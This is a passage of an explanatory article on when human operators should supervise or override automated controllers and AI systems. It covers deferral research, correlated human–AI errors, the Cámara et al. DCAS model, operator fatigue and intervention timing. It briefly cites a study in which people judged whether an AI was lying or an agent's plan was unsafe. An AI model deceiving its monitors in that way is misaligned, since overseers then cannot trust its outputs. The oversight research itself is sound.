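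Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the same theory to AI oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, using it to analyse how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists influences on monitoring, including whether the relevant cues are visible in time and how serious the overseer believes the consequences of errors and interventions to be. Visibility mainly affects sensitivity, while beliefs about consequences affect the criterion. Telling an operator to be more careful may therefore only reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other, whereas a better gauge can reduce both.

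### Choosing which decisions to hand over

If the flags are good, an operator who would do harm by supervising all 600 decisions can be very useful by reviewing only the flagged ones. The flags described earlier cover 18 decisions a day and catch nine of the 12 errors, so $p$ is 50% among the flagged cases. Even if each review takes two minutes and costs $1, it gains $38.50 on average, or $693 over the day. The other 582 decisions contain three errors, and supervising them at 20 cents each would lose 78 cents per decision.

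Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study a system that automatically accepts cases with a high confidence score, rejects those with a low one and sends the rest to people. Widening this middle band sends people more cases that the machine would have got right anyway, and in their simulations the extra review eventually adds almost nothing.

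Research on "learning to defer" trains a model to hand a case to a person when the person is more likely than the machine to get it right, allowing for the time and effort of asking. A person may find the cases where the machine's confidence is lowest even harder, so these may not be the ones to hand over.

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested the idea on 324 chest X-rays. Up to ten radiologists had judged whether each image showed signs of various conditions, with and without an AI's help. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled their answers into one composite radiologist. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, while the composite radiologist was right 91.9% of the time without the AI's help and 92.3% with it.

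A router that chose between the AI and the unaided radiologist did no better than the AI alone. The researchers then added a third option, a radiologist who could see the AI's output. The best version of this router reached 97.5% accuracy and passed 38.2% of cases to a radiologist, with or without the AI's output. It chose among the three options based only on the condition in question, without using the image.

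This suggests that sorting decisions by type could help self-adaptive systems a lot. A web service might learn to refer server removals to the operator and leave the dimmer to the controller. But the dataset is small, the 97.5% is the best result from many versions of the router, and a composite of several radiologists may be more consistent than any one of them. The researchers found similar gains on two larger datasets, but there they had to simulate the AI-assisted readings.

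Other recent results are less favourable. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people recruited online with the language model GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents and deception. Choosing between the human and model answers by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%. On the questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people only 28.4%, so handing those questions to people would have lowered accuracy. Specialists would probably have done better on the harder science questions. Flagging cases for the operator of a web service could fail in the same way if the cases that are hard for the controller are also hard for the operator.

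Deferral methods also tend to treat the person's accuracy as fixed. Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, criticise this assumption and give their router a record of how much work the person has already done, which outperformed existing methods in their experiments. A flag that is worth the operator's time early in a shift may not be worth it later, when $h$ is lower.

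### When the operator and the controller make the same mistakes

The value of $h$ depends on why the controller was wrong. Suppose the 80% comes from training drills in which the controller made errors but the operator's instruments worked. In operation, some errors come from a faulty sensor that feeds both the controller and the operator's dashboard. If the operator trusts that sensor and catches none of these errors, $h$ falls to $0.8(1-s)$, where $s$ is the share of errors with this cause. The rate of false overrides stays the same. At a $p$ of 2%, supervision loses money once $s$ exceeds about 26%. If half the errors come from the shared sensor, the 42-cent gain becomes a 38-cent loss.

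A dashboard that shares the controller's data source also gives the operator false reassurance. Suppose the operator believes a decision has a 2% chance of being wrong, then sees nothing suspicious on the dashboard. If the dashboard had its own sensors and exposed 80% of errors, the chance would fall to about 0.4%, but it stays at 2% if the dashboard only repeats the controller's readings. Amin and colleagues call treating overlapping evidence as independent "correlation neglect". In their model, people who do this count the same evidence twice, which can make their decisions worse even when the AI's advice contains useful information.

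During Slack's outage in January 2021, one fault made the autoscaler more likely to be wrong and its errors harder to diagnose. An overloaded network misled the autoscaler and also took down the engineers' dashboards and alerts, because the dashboards ran in a different part of the network from their database. An external monitoring service had raised the first alarm. The engineers could still query the underlying measurements directly, but much less efficiently. Slack decided to move the dashboards next to their database so that they would no longer depend on the network connection between the two.

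People and machines can make the same errors even when they don't share a sensor. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI was lying and whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Majority answers from groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI was right 65.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority answer would have been right and the AI wrong on about 22% of questions, but this happened on only 12.7%. Shared errors therefore removed about two-fifths of the chances for people to correct the AI.

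The AI was right and the people were wrong on 15.5% of questions, so always siding with the people would have lowered accuracy. A perfect router would have reached 78.0% accuracy. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models, even the best routing method for each, chosen with hindsight, was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better single source.

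People's errors overlapped more with the AI's when they saw its suggestions. Without help, people were right on 36.7% of the questions that the AI got wrong, compared with 20.6% when they saw up to three candidate answers from the AI. The researchers warn that the comparison doesn't prove that the suggestions caused the drop. On a web service, an operator who reads the controller's recommendation before looking at the site may lose some of the independence that makes a second opinion useful.

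Still, the people's errors correlated less with each AI's errors than the two AIs' errors did with each other (0.41 versus 0.60), so a person was a more independent check than the other model. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also found positively correlated errors on forecasting questions and in predictions of survey experiments. Instructing the language model to think differently from people did not reliably fix this.

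Independent evidence is a more promising remedy. A separate probe that loads the website from outside can provide a check on the controller's sensor. In drills, an operator can write down a choice before seeing the controller's, which also makes $h$ and $f$ easier to measure. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a similar method. When a person's first answer differed from the AI's, it counts how often the person switched when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

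### Clustered errors and rare disasters

The rule uses a single $p$, but errors may come in bursts. One mistake can lead to another, as when a coding agent misreads a test, edits the wrong file and then relies on the misleading result. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studied this in AI agents that carry out long tasks, comparing models that remembered recent incidents with otherwise similar models that did not.

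The models with memory predicted new incidents better on two datasets, one with 52 incidents in 78 held-out coding sessions and the other with 270 failures among 9,017 decisions. The paper describes the analysis as exploratory, and the labels for the coding sessions are provisional. A web service's controller may behave differently from a coding agent, though a sensor that stays faulty would produce much the same pattern.

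When errors cluster, watching only the decisions that follow a known error can improve the outcome even if watching every decision doesn't. Suppose the improved controller is wrong 1% of the time on average, but 5.5% of the time in the 60 decisions a day that follow a known error and 0.5% of the time otherwise. With the original $h$ and $f$, watching all 600 decisions still loses $234 a day, while watching only those 60 gains about $195 a day.

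Rare disasters are harder to allow for, because $G$ is an average and the records may contain no examples of the worst case. Suppose that, besides its ordinary errors, the controller makes one decision in a million that would take the whole site down and cost $1 million. If the operator would stop 80% of these, supervising each decision is worth 80 cents more, and the 39-cent loss at a $p$ of 1% becomes a 41-cent gain. At 600 decisions a day, the controller would make such a decision about once every four and a half years. In four years out of five, the accounts would show only the losses from supervision, and a manager who relied on them would remove the operator. The 80% is also a guess about how an operator would react to an event they may never have seen.

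An average doesn't show how much outcomes vary, even when everyone knows the odds. In Lynn and colleagues' example, cycling in the rain loses 50 points on average, but 10 in light rain and 90 in heavy rain, so someone who dislikes risk would lean towards driving. Similarly, a company that could not survive a $1 million loss might reasonably pay more than 80 cents per decision to avoid it. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value for choosing between people and automation.

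Estimating $G$ and $L$ separately for each type of decision usually makes more sense than supervising every decision to prevent one disaster. If a decision could cost $1 million if wrong and $20 if needlessly stopped, the threshold is about a 1 in 50,000 chance that it is wrong, so almost any doubt justifies stopping it. But an override can also cause the disaster. If an operator cancels new servers just before a real surge and the site goes down, $L$ is the $1 million, so the operator needs to be almost certain that the servers are unnecessary before cancelling them.

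## Can the system calculate in advance whether to involve a person?

The expected-value rule uses averages, but operators differ in experience, and their fatigue and workload change from hour to hour. A controller with this information could estimate in each case whether a person is likely to help. *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, 2015) showed how to do this for a piece of industrial software. The person in its model carries out a change at the controller's request and doesn't supervise the controller, so the results don't apply directly to overrides. Several research groups have since built some of the parts that a model of overrides would need.

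### Two ways to add capacity

The Data Acquisition and Control Service (DCAS), made by the company Critical Software, collects readings from sensors on wind towers, solar panels and other renewable energy equipment. Machines called processor nodes request data from the devices and pass it to a database. Each request ties up one of the node's polling processes until the device replies or the request times out, and this waiting is the main limit on performance. The first aim is to collect data as close as possible to the planned rate, and the second is to run few nodes, because each one costs money.

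DCAS can ease the load by polling unresponsive devices less often, or by running more polling processes on a node with spare capacity. When the nodes are full and new devices join the network, it needs another node, which it can add in two ways:

- **Automatically.** The controller switches on a node that staff installed earlier and attaches the new devices to it. It cannot move devices that already belong to other nodes. This adds 80 requests per second, and the controller allows 10 seconds for the effect to appear.
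- **Through an operator.** The controller sends a text message to an operator, who decides which devices belong on which node, restarts the affected nodes and deploys a new one. Because the operator can rearrange existing devices too, this adds 150 requests per second. The controller allows 50 seconds, and if the attempt has failed by then, it falls back on the automatic method.

Either way, the extra node costs $1 an hour. The operator therefore offers nearly twice the improvement, but takes five times as long and may not succeed. To compare the options, Cámara and colleagues use a utility function that gives performance four times the weight of cost:

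$$U = 0.8\,\frac{\text{requests per second}}{\text{maximum requests per second}} + 0.2\left(1 - \frac{\text{active nodes}}{\text{available nodes}}\right)$$

Suppose the network could handle at most 500 requests per second with four nodes, and now handles 250 with two. (These capacities are invented.) Utility is 0.5 at each second. The automatic method raises it to 0.578, and a successful operator raises it to 0.69. If each change takes effect at the end of its window, the totals over 200 seconds are:

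- automatic method: 10 × 0.5 + 190 × 0.578 = 114.8
- operator succeeds: 50 × 0.5 + 150 × 0.69 = 128.5
- operator fails and the controller falls back: 60 × 0.5 + 140 × 0.578 = 110.9

Asking the operator gains 13.7 if it works and loses 3.9 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 3.9/17.6, or about 22%. The threshold is low because a failure only causes a delay.

The answer also depends on what the owners want. If they reversed the weights and cared mainly about cost, adding a node by either method would lower utility, so the controller should do nothing. *Evaluating Trade-offs of Human Involvement in Self-adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Garlan and colleagues, 2016), a book chapter that develops the same approach, reports experiments in which outcomes varied with business preferences and with how people were involved.

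### Opportunity, willingness and capability

To estimate the chance of success, Cámara and colleagues describe the operator by three factors from earlier research on the security of systems that depend on people.

Opportunity covers whether the operator can do the task at all. It equals 1 if the operator is on site and not busy, and 0 otherwise.

Willingness covers passing conditions that affect whether the operator will see the task through. The example uses stress, $s$, on a scale from 0 to 10:

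$$W = \frac{10 - s}{10}$$

Capability covers lasting attributes. The example uses training, $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$C = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t > 0.8 \\ t & \text{if } 0.4 \le t \le 0.8 \\ t/3 & \text{if } t < 0.4 \end{cases}$$

When the operator has the opportunity to act, the probability of success is $W \times C$. An operator with training of 0.7 and stress of 2 has a willingness of 0.8 and a capability of 0.7, so the probability is 0.56. In the invented example, asking this operator gives an expected utility of 0.56 × 128.5 + 0.44 × 110.9, or about 120.8, which is higher than the automatic method's 114.8. If the same operator's stress rises to 8, the probability falls to 0.14 and the expected utility to about 113.4, so the controller should add the node itself.

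### The game and the model checker

A real system has to track more than three totals, such as whether the operator is busy with another job or whether an earlier change is still taking effect when the next decision is due. Cámara and colleagues therefore represent the situation as a stochastic game. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) defines such a game as having a set of players and a set of states, where each state belongs to one player, who chooses an action there. The action leads to each possible next state with a known probability.

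The DCAS game is between the system, which includes both the controller and the operator, and an environment that tries to keep utility as low as possible. They take turns. A state records the time, the number of active nodes, the request rate, whether the operator is busy and how long the current change has been under way. If the system asks the operator for a new node, the operator becomes busy and a counter starts. When the counter runs out, the attempt succeeds with probability $W \times C$.

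A program called PRISM-games then analyses the game. It is a probabilistic model checker, which means that it works through every course of events the model allows and weighs each by its probability, whereas a simulation tries out a sample. Cámara and colleagues give it this query:

$$\langle\langle sys \rangle\rangle\, R^{rGU}_{\max=?}\,[F^{c}\; t = 200]$$

The double brackets name the player or coalition whose best result the program should find. $R$ labeled $rGU$ is the accumulated utility, and the last part stops the count at time 200. The query returns the highest expected utility that the system can guarantee by then, whatever the environment does.

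In this example the environment can only move the clock forward, so the guarantee is less demanding than it sounds. The environment cannot slow the network or send a surge of new devices, although the method would allow both. Because the environment has no real choices, the game reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of planning when the outcomes of actions are uncertain.

### What the 8.93 measures

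Cámara and colleagues ran the model checker for each point on a grid of training and stress levels. At each point, they compared acting automatically with asking the operator first, and selected the better strategy.

| Strategy | Mean utility over the grid | Shortfall from the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always automatic | 112.75 | 5.42 |
| Always ask the operator first | 114.66 | 3.51 |
| Whichever is better at each point | 118.17 | 0 |

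The operator was the better choice at 45.12% of the points, but never at stress levels above 8 or with training below 0.4. With training near the top of the scale and little stress, the operator strategy reached more than 140.

The paper also gives an "average improvement" of 8.93 for choosing case by case, which it presents as 7.94% over the automatic strategy and 7.81% over the manual one. These percentages are too high because the 8.93 is defined in a footnote as the difference between the better and the worse strategy at each point. A system that always used the automatic strategy would already be using the better one at more than half of the points, and would gain nothing there from choosing. The correct gain is 118.17 − 112.75 = 5.42, or 4.8%, over always using the automatic strategy, and 118.17 − 114.66 = 3.51, or 3.1%, over always asking the operator.

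The paper's averages confirm this reading. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them, and (112.75 + 114.66 + 8.93)/2 is exactly 118.17. The two gains also add up to 8.93, as they should, because the choice improves on only one of the strategies at any point.

Choosing when to involve the operator is still better under the smaller figures. The 5.42 becomes an average advantage of about 12 when spread over only the points where the operator is better. Where the operator is worse, the average loss is about 6.4. The loss is smaller because the controller still adds a node after a failed attempt.

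The results also suggest that an operator is worth asking only if their chance of success exceeds a threshold somewhere between 13% and 20%. The model selects a highly trained operator at a stress level of 8, who has a 20% chance, but rejects a completely calm one with training just under 0.4, who has about a 13% chance. An operator with training of 0.7 is therefore worth asking at a stress level of 7 (a 21% chance) but not at 9 (a 7% chance). This threshold is low, and it would rise if a failed attempt did lasting damage.

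### How far to trust the figures

The study included no experiments with people. The formulas for willingness and capability are illustrations, and nothing suggests that real operators follow them. For example, under these formulas, raising an operator's training from 0.39 to 0.40 triples their capability. Multiplying the two factors also assumes that stress harms an expert and a beginner in the same proportion. Cámara and colleagues suggest that engineers could learn the effects and delays of each change from experts or from records of similar systems. They leave live experiments with people for future work.

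The averages treat every combination of training and stress as equally common. A company with well-trained, moderately busy staff would ask the operator far more often than 45% of the time, while one that relied on exhausted beginners might never ask. The 4.8% gain is an average over this grid of combinations, so a company would have to recalculate it for its own staff.

Some of the model's simplifications favour the operator, who is on site and free when the request arrives. Fifty seconds is also very little time to read a text message, reassign devices, restart machines and deploy a new one. Another simplification favours the automation: the automatic method always succeeds. During Slack's outage, however, the service that prepared new servers broke down when the autoscaler requested too many.

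The method is still useful despite these objections, because an engineer can replace any of the assumed numbers and rerun the model checker to see which kinds of operator would be worth involving under the new assumptions.

### From doing a task to overriding a decision

The DCAS operator only carries out a task the controller has chosen, whereas an operator on the loop has to judge whether a decision the controller has already made is wrong.

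A single probability of success cannot describe that judgement. The model needs both $h$ and $f$, the operator's chances of overriding a wrong decision and a right one. It also needs the utility of all four outcomes: a wrong decision that stands ($U_{\text{wrong}}$) or that the operator corrects ($U_{\text{fixed}}$), and a right decision that stands ($U_{\text{right}}$) or that the operator spoils ($U_{\text{spoiled}}$). With $p$ and $c$ as in the expected-value rule, the expected utility under supervision is

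$$p\,[\,h\,U_{\text{fixed}} + (1-h)\,U_{\text{wrong}}\,] + (1-p)\,[\,(1-f)\,U_{\text{right}} + f\,U_{\text{spoiled}}\,] - c$$

Subtracting the expected utility without supervision from the expected utility with it gives $p\,h\,G - (1-p)\,f\,L - c$. This is that rule, with $G = U_{\text{fixed}} - U_{\text{wrong}}$ and $L = U_{\text{right}} - U_{\text{spoiled}}$. A model checker could compute the four utilities, including the effects of latency and the controller's subsequent actions.

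Willingness also works differently for overrides than in the DCAS model, where a more willing operator is always better. An operator who is more willing to override will cancel more good decisions as well as more bad ones. Suppose stress makes the web service's operator act on only half of all suspicions, so that $h$ falls from 80% to 40% and $f$ from 5% to 2.5%. When 2% of decisions are wrong, the value of supervision falls from 42 cents per decision to 11. When only 1% are wrong, the operator's reluctance reduces the loss from 39 cents per decision to about 30. In signal detection terms, willingness mostly changes the operator's criterion, while training may improve sensitivity.

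A harder problem is that the controller cannot work out $p$ from its own model. It chooses the action that the model rates best, so if the model could show that this choice was wrong, the controller would choose another. In the DCAS game, the system player always knows the true state. An operator might help when a sensor is faulty or a goal is outdated, but a controller that treats its readings as correct cannot detect either problem. Engineers therefore have to estimate $p$ from outside the controller, for instance from past incidents or an independent probe, and add to the model a hidden fact about whether the controller's information is correct. Models with hidden facts are usually much harder to solve.

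### Models in which the operator can intervene

*Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) provides one of the pieces needed for this calculation. It uses one model of what happens when the operator is in control, another for when the controller is, and a third of the operator's attention. The operator can take over only in certain mental states and may turn down a request when the workload is high.

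In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) study a drone that watches a road network. The drone mostly flies itself while an operator steers its camera and decides how many times it should circle each target. At some checkpoints the operator can also choose the next road. According to the account in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), the chance of a good image depends on the operator's proficiency, workload and a measure of fatigue.

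Accounting for operator fatigue would matter for the web service. Feng and colleagues cite a study of people watching for rare signals, in which response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70–80% of their initial level. If the web service's operator caught 60% of errors instead of 80%, with no change in false overrides, the value of supervision at a $p$ of 2% would drop from 42 cents per decision to 2 cents.

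In one version of their model, Feng and colleagues also treat the operator as a separate player and look for a flight plan that works even if the operator makes the worst possible choices. Cámara and colleagues had proposed using separate players as a next step in their own work, because people's motives may conflict with policy. Planning for the worst case can be too pessimistic. If the operator of the web service may cancel any decision, the worst possible operator cancels every new server, and no controller can guarantee a usable site. For the guarantee to be useful, the designer has to limit what the operator can do, or how often. Feng and colleagues call their operator model hypothetical because they based it on broad trends in human factors research and did not fit it to particular people.

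Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, come closest to a human on the loop. Their robot chooses both an action and one of four levels of autonomy: a person performs the action, a person approves it beforehand, a person supervises and may override it, or the robot acts alone. At the supervised level, the chance of going from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ is

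$$(1-\lambda)\,T(s,a,s') + \lambda\,\tau(s,a,s')$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that the person overrides the action, $T$ describes where the action leads if nobody interferes, and $\tau$ describes where the person takes the system after an override. The robot also applies a penalty for the person's effort. It learns $\lambda$ and $\tau$ from experience, but it must get a person's permission before trying a level of autonomy that its current limits rule out.

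In one simulation, a robot delivered packages across a campus with busy crossings and doors that it could not always open. At first it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions. It acted under supervision for half of its actions at the 25th delivery and for none by the 100th, because supervision was not worthwhile on this task once the robot had learned what it could do. By the 150th delivery it acted alone for 87.5% of its actions and handed the rest to a person. It needed about 275 responses from the simulated person to reach that point.

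In a second simulation, a self-driving car had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. It could stop and ask for approval before moving out, but waiting for an answer in the oncoming lane would have been dangerous. Basich and colleagues therefore ruled out approval there and allowed only supervision or full human control.

This approach is weak for deciding when an override helps because $\lambda$ measures how often people intervene, not how often they are right. The web service's operator overrides 6.5% of all decisions when $p$ is 2%. Somebody who cancelled 6.5% of decisions at random would have the same $\lambda$ but would lose the company $1.34 per decision, whereas the operator gains it 42 cents. Basich and colleagues assume that people respond appropriately apart from occasional mistakes, but acknowledge that a person who misjudges the robot's abilities will hold it back. Somebody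 has to establish afterwards which overrides were justified in order to separate $h$ from $f$.

### Operators simulated in more detail

*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) derives formulas for the operator from ACT-R rather than using handwritten ones. ACT-R is a simulation of human thinking that perceives, decides and acts in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. (HCPS stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems, such as cars that share control with their drivers.) A learning algorithm feeds situations to the simulated driver and uses the responses to build a simpler model with a limited number of states. Another program then searches for a way the automation can keep the car safe whatever this simplified driver does.

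If no such strategy exists, the engineers can make the driver model more detailed or give the automation more power, for example by allowing it to brake as well as sound an alarm. This helps them work out how much the automation has to know about the person. But the guarantee covers only behaviour that the simplified model includes. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose checking each strategy against the full simulation and correcting the model when the strategy fails, though they had not yet applied the correction step in their driving example. Even if the model matched ACT-R perfectly, ACT-R might not match a particular driver.

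The fatigue-aware router by Zhang and colleagues, which decides whether a person or an AI should handle a case, also relies on simulated people. Their accuracy improves as they warm up, then declines along an S-shaped curve as work accumulates. Only cases that the router sends to a person add to that person's fatigue. This is reasonable for people who can rest between cases, but not for an operator on the loop, who has to keep watching while the controller works. A model of supervision would need to include hours of monitoring as well as the number of interventions.

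Other researchers have applied this kind of probabilistic reasoning to explanations. *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021) uses it for advance notices that operators may ignore.

### Measuring the operator

All these calculations need up-to-date information about a person. Training records and shift schedules are easy to obtain, but stress and attention are not.

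In the master's thesis *Determining the Effectiveness of Human Interaction in Human-in-the-Loop Systems*, Lloyd (2016) tried to measure opportunity, willingness and capability directly. The thesis describes self-adaptive software that predicts the stock market and sometimes involves a human expert, depending on the expert's brain activity, recorded by electroencephalography (EEG). All three measures helped to predict whether the software would do better with or without the expert, and willingness was the best predictor. These results from real people give the three-part model some support, but forecasting share prices is very different from supervising a controller.

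*Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes a MAPE loop that also monitors the driver. Eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch record gaze, heart rate and sweating. A neural network then predicts whether the driver would respond to a request to take over (with 96% accuracy), how quickly (93%) and how well (83%). If the driver seems inattentive, the controller can sound alerts or slow the car.

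Calinescu and colleagues consider this accurate enough because the car can stop safely by itself if a prediction is wrong. A system that depended on the operator to prevent an accident would need greater accuracy. They found it easy to determine how fast the controller reacts, but much harder to determine how quickly drivers' attention changes under each combination of alerts and speed. Even their small example, with three levels of attention, two alerts and two speeds, has more than 100 trillion possible controllers. Software can search that many options, but their ranking depends on rates that somebody must estimate from drivers' behaviour.

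Measuring operators also changes their position at work. *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that monitoring fatigue requires sensitive data such as heart rate. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which concerns people who direct swarms of robots in emergencies, warns that employers may use such data to decide who is promoted or who is fit to work. It adds that operators often cannot see why the system has taken a task away from them, and that models trained on neurotypical people may misread others. Operators who expect a high stress reading to count against them have a reason to avoid being measured, which would make the readings less reliable.

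A web service could start with less intrusive information, such as how long the operator has been on shift, how many alerts they have handled and how they performed in recent drills. Drills with known errors measure $h$ and $f$ directly, whereas heart rate is useful only if its relationship to the quality of the operator's overrides is already known.

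## When should the operator act at once, and when is it better to wait?

An operator who correctly judges that the controller is wrong can still do harm by intervening at the wrong moment. The deadline is the last moment an intervention can prevent lasting damage. The settling time is how long the system needs to reach a steady state after a change, and a command given before that time has passed can undo progress the system was making.

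### The deadline

To intervene, an operator has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. The remedy then has its own latency. If the harm becomes irreversible at time $T$ after the controller's mistake, the intervention is in time only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{latency}} < T$$

Suppose a faulty sensor makes the web service's controller remove one of its ten servers at noon and another every minute after that. At 12:04 the remaining five crash under the load, and customers lose the orders they were placing. The operator takes 90 seconds to notice the problem, 60 to find the cause, 30 to choose a remedy and 20 to enter the command, finishing at 12:03:20. Suspending removals works immediately, so it prevents the crash with 40 seconds to spare. A replacement server takes 60 seconds to start, so it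 would be ready 20 seconds after the crash.

The operator could also suspend removals before looking for the cause, which would stop the damage at about 12:02 and leave plenty of time to investigate. Suspending first makes sense when it does little harm and is easy to reverse, because the override threshold is then low. But some deadlines are too short for anyone to respond. Reddit's autoscaler shut down many healthy servers in 16 seconds, and only a limit set beforehand could have stopped it.

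### The settling time

An operator who forgets about latency can mistake a correct decision for a failed one. Suppose a surge at noon pushes the load on ten servers from 60% to 84%. The controller orders four more, which will bring the load back to 60% when they are ready at 12:01:10, but the operator loses patience at 12:00:40.

If the operator cancels the four unfinished servers and orders four more, the new ones will be ready at 12:01:40, so the site will stay slow for an extra 30 seconds. An operator who did this every 50 seconds would never get a new server.

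Ordering four servers on top of the controller's four does less harm. At 12:01:40 the site has 18 servers at 47% load, and the controller removes the surplus. If the operator mistakes this removal for another error and orders the servers again, the two will keep reversing each other's changes. Otherwise, running four extra servers for ten minutes at $1 an hour each costs only 67 cents. If the controller's servers had really failed to start, ordering replacements at 12:00:40 instead of waiting until 12:01:10 would have ended the slowdown 30 seconds sooner. If avoiding those 30 seconds is worth $20, the extra order is worth placing whenever the chance of such a failure is above about 3%. Much larger orders can be riskier, as Slack's outage showed.

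Autoscalers often allow for unfinished changes. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* explains that the autoscaler sets aside copies of a program that are still starting when it calculates processor load. An operator looking at a graph of average load has to account for those copies mentally. A dashboard showing "four servers starting, ready in 30 seconds" would help, and the controller could count the operator's pending servers along with its own before ordering more.

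*Passivity-Based Control of Human-Robotic Networks with Inter-Robot Communication Delays and Experimental Verification* (2017) reports an experiment in which only some of the robots received the operator's commands directly, and the rest followed those robots. When the researchers delayed the messages between robots, the followers lagged, and the operator kept readjusting before the group had caught up. The group arrived about 70 seconds later than it had without the delay. The delay would have slowed the robots anyway, so it isn't clear how much of the 70 seconds came from the readjustments.

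### Neglect benevolence

On the web service, the operator waits mainly to find out whether the controller's change will work. Research on robot swarms suggests another reason, which can apply even to an operator who knows the exact state of the system. A swarm is a large group of simple robots that coordinate by reacting to their neighbours, and it needs time to organise itself after each command. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, use the term "neglect benevolence" for the idea that leaving the swarm alone for a while before the next command may improve the result. (Neglect tolerance, by contrast, is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance suffers.)

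In one experiment, 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre-square area containing 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so the robots had to stay close together. The operator could stop the swarm, give it a heading, or apply "constraints" that pulled distant neighbours together and pushed crowded ones apart.

Each robot misread a new heading by a random amount. Every two seconds, it adjusted its direction to the average of its own and its neighbours', until connected robots all moved the same way. Another heading command reintroduced random errors, so the averaging had to start again.

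Every participant did the task under three conditions, in random order. One had no delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the swarm and the screen image was 10 seconds old, so the operator waited 20 seconds to see a command take effect. The third had the same delays plus a predictive display, which showed where each robot would be by the time a new command could take effect.

| Condition | Targets found | Commands issued | Connectivity |
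|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.86 | 27.81 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.71 | 17.76 | 0.111 |
| Delay with predictive display | 18.86 | 18.86 | 0.116 |

Connectivity measures how well linked the robots are, and it is zero if the swarm has split into separate groups. With the delay, people issued about a third fewer commands and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence, because each command had more time to take effect before the next one interrupted it.

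But participants found fewer targets with the delay, and finding targets was the point of the task, so the experiment supports waiting only indirectly. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016), a lecture by one of the researchers, cites the experiment as showing that delayed input could improve performance, but this is true only of connectivity. The delay also gave people old information while making them wait. A more direct test would show operators the swarm's current state and vary only how long they had to wait between commands.

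The participants' own habits also don't show whether it is better to act at once or wait. Some applied the constraints after most of their heading commands, and their swarms covered more ground but ended up further off course. Others rarely applied them and let the robots converge on a direction first. Both groups found about the same number of targets.

### Predictive displays

With the predictive display, participants found an average of 18.86 targets, not significantly different from the 19.86 they found without delay. Walker and colleagues conclude that the display removed the handicap, which may be too strong a claim for an experiment with 21 people. The display recovered about two-thirds of the lost targets, but only about half of the lost coverage in the areas richest in targets (1.24 square metres per second, compared with 0.98 with the delay alone and 1.47 with no delay).

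The display extended each robot's current course in a straight line. A web service could similarly plot the expected load once all pending servers have started. The forecast should include a time by which the operator ought to see an improvement, so that a failed change is easy to notice. Like any other check on the controller, the forecast would work best with independent readings.

How much delay an operator can tolerate depends on the task. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people driving a robot remotely slowed down as the delay grew, with the first statistically significant drop in speed between 200 and 300 milliseconds. A delay that short would not matter to an operator starting servers that take a minute to come into service.

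### Why there can be a best moment

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) defined the idea mathematically in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*. As Sycara presents it, the definition assumes a system with known dynamics, a measure of performance such as the time taken to reach a goal, and a single command that sends the system to a new goal. A state is neglect benevolent if giving the command in that state leads to a worse result than delaying it. The system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

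Let $x(s)$ be the state of the system at time $s$, when the operator gives the command, and let $C(x)$ be the time needed to reach the new goal from state $x$. The total time is

$$T(s) = s + C(x(s))$$

Waiting to override gets the system to the new goal sooner if it shortens the time the system needs after the override by more than the length of the wait. This can happen when the system is already moving towards that goal faster than it would under the new command.

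In an invented example, a robot's speed is proportional to its distance from its goal, and is 1 metre per second when the goal is 10 metres away. The robot sets off from 0 towards a goal at 10 metres, but the operator now wants it within 10 centimetres of the 5-metre mark. With distances in metres and times in seconds, $C(x) = 10\ln(|x-5|/0.1)$ outside that margin and zero inside it.

| Operator gives the command after | Robot's position at that moment | Total time to reach the new goal |
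|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 39 s |
| 5 s | 3.9 m | 29 s |
| 6.7 s | 4.9 m | 6.7 s |
| 8 s | 5.5 m | 24 s |
| 30 s | 9.5 m | 68 s |

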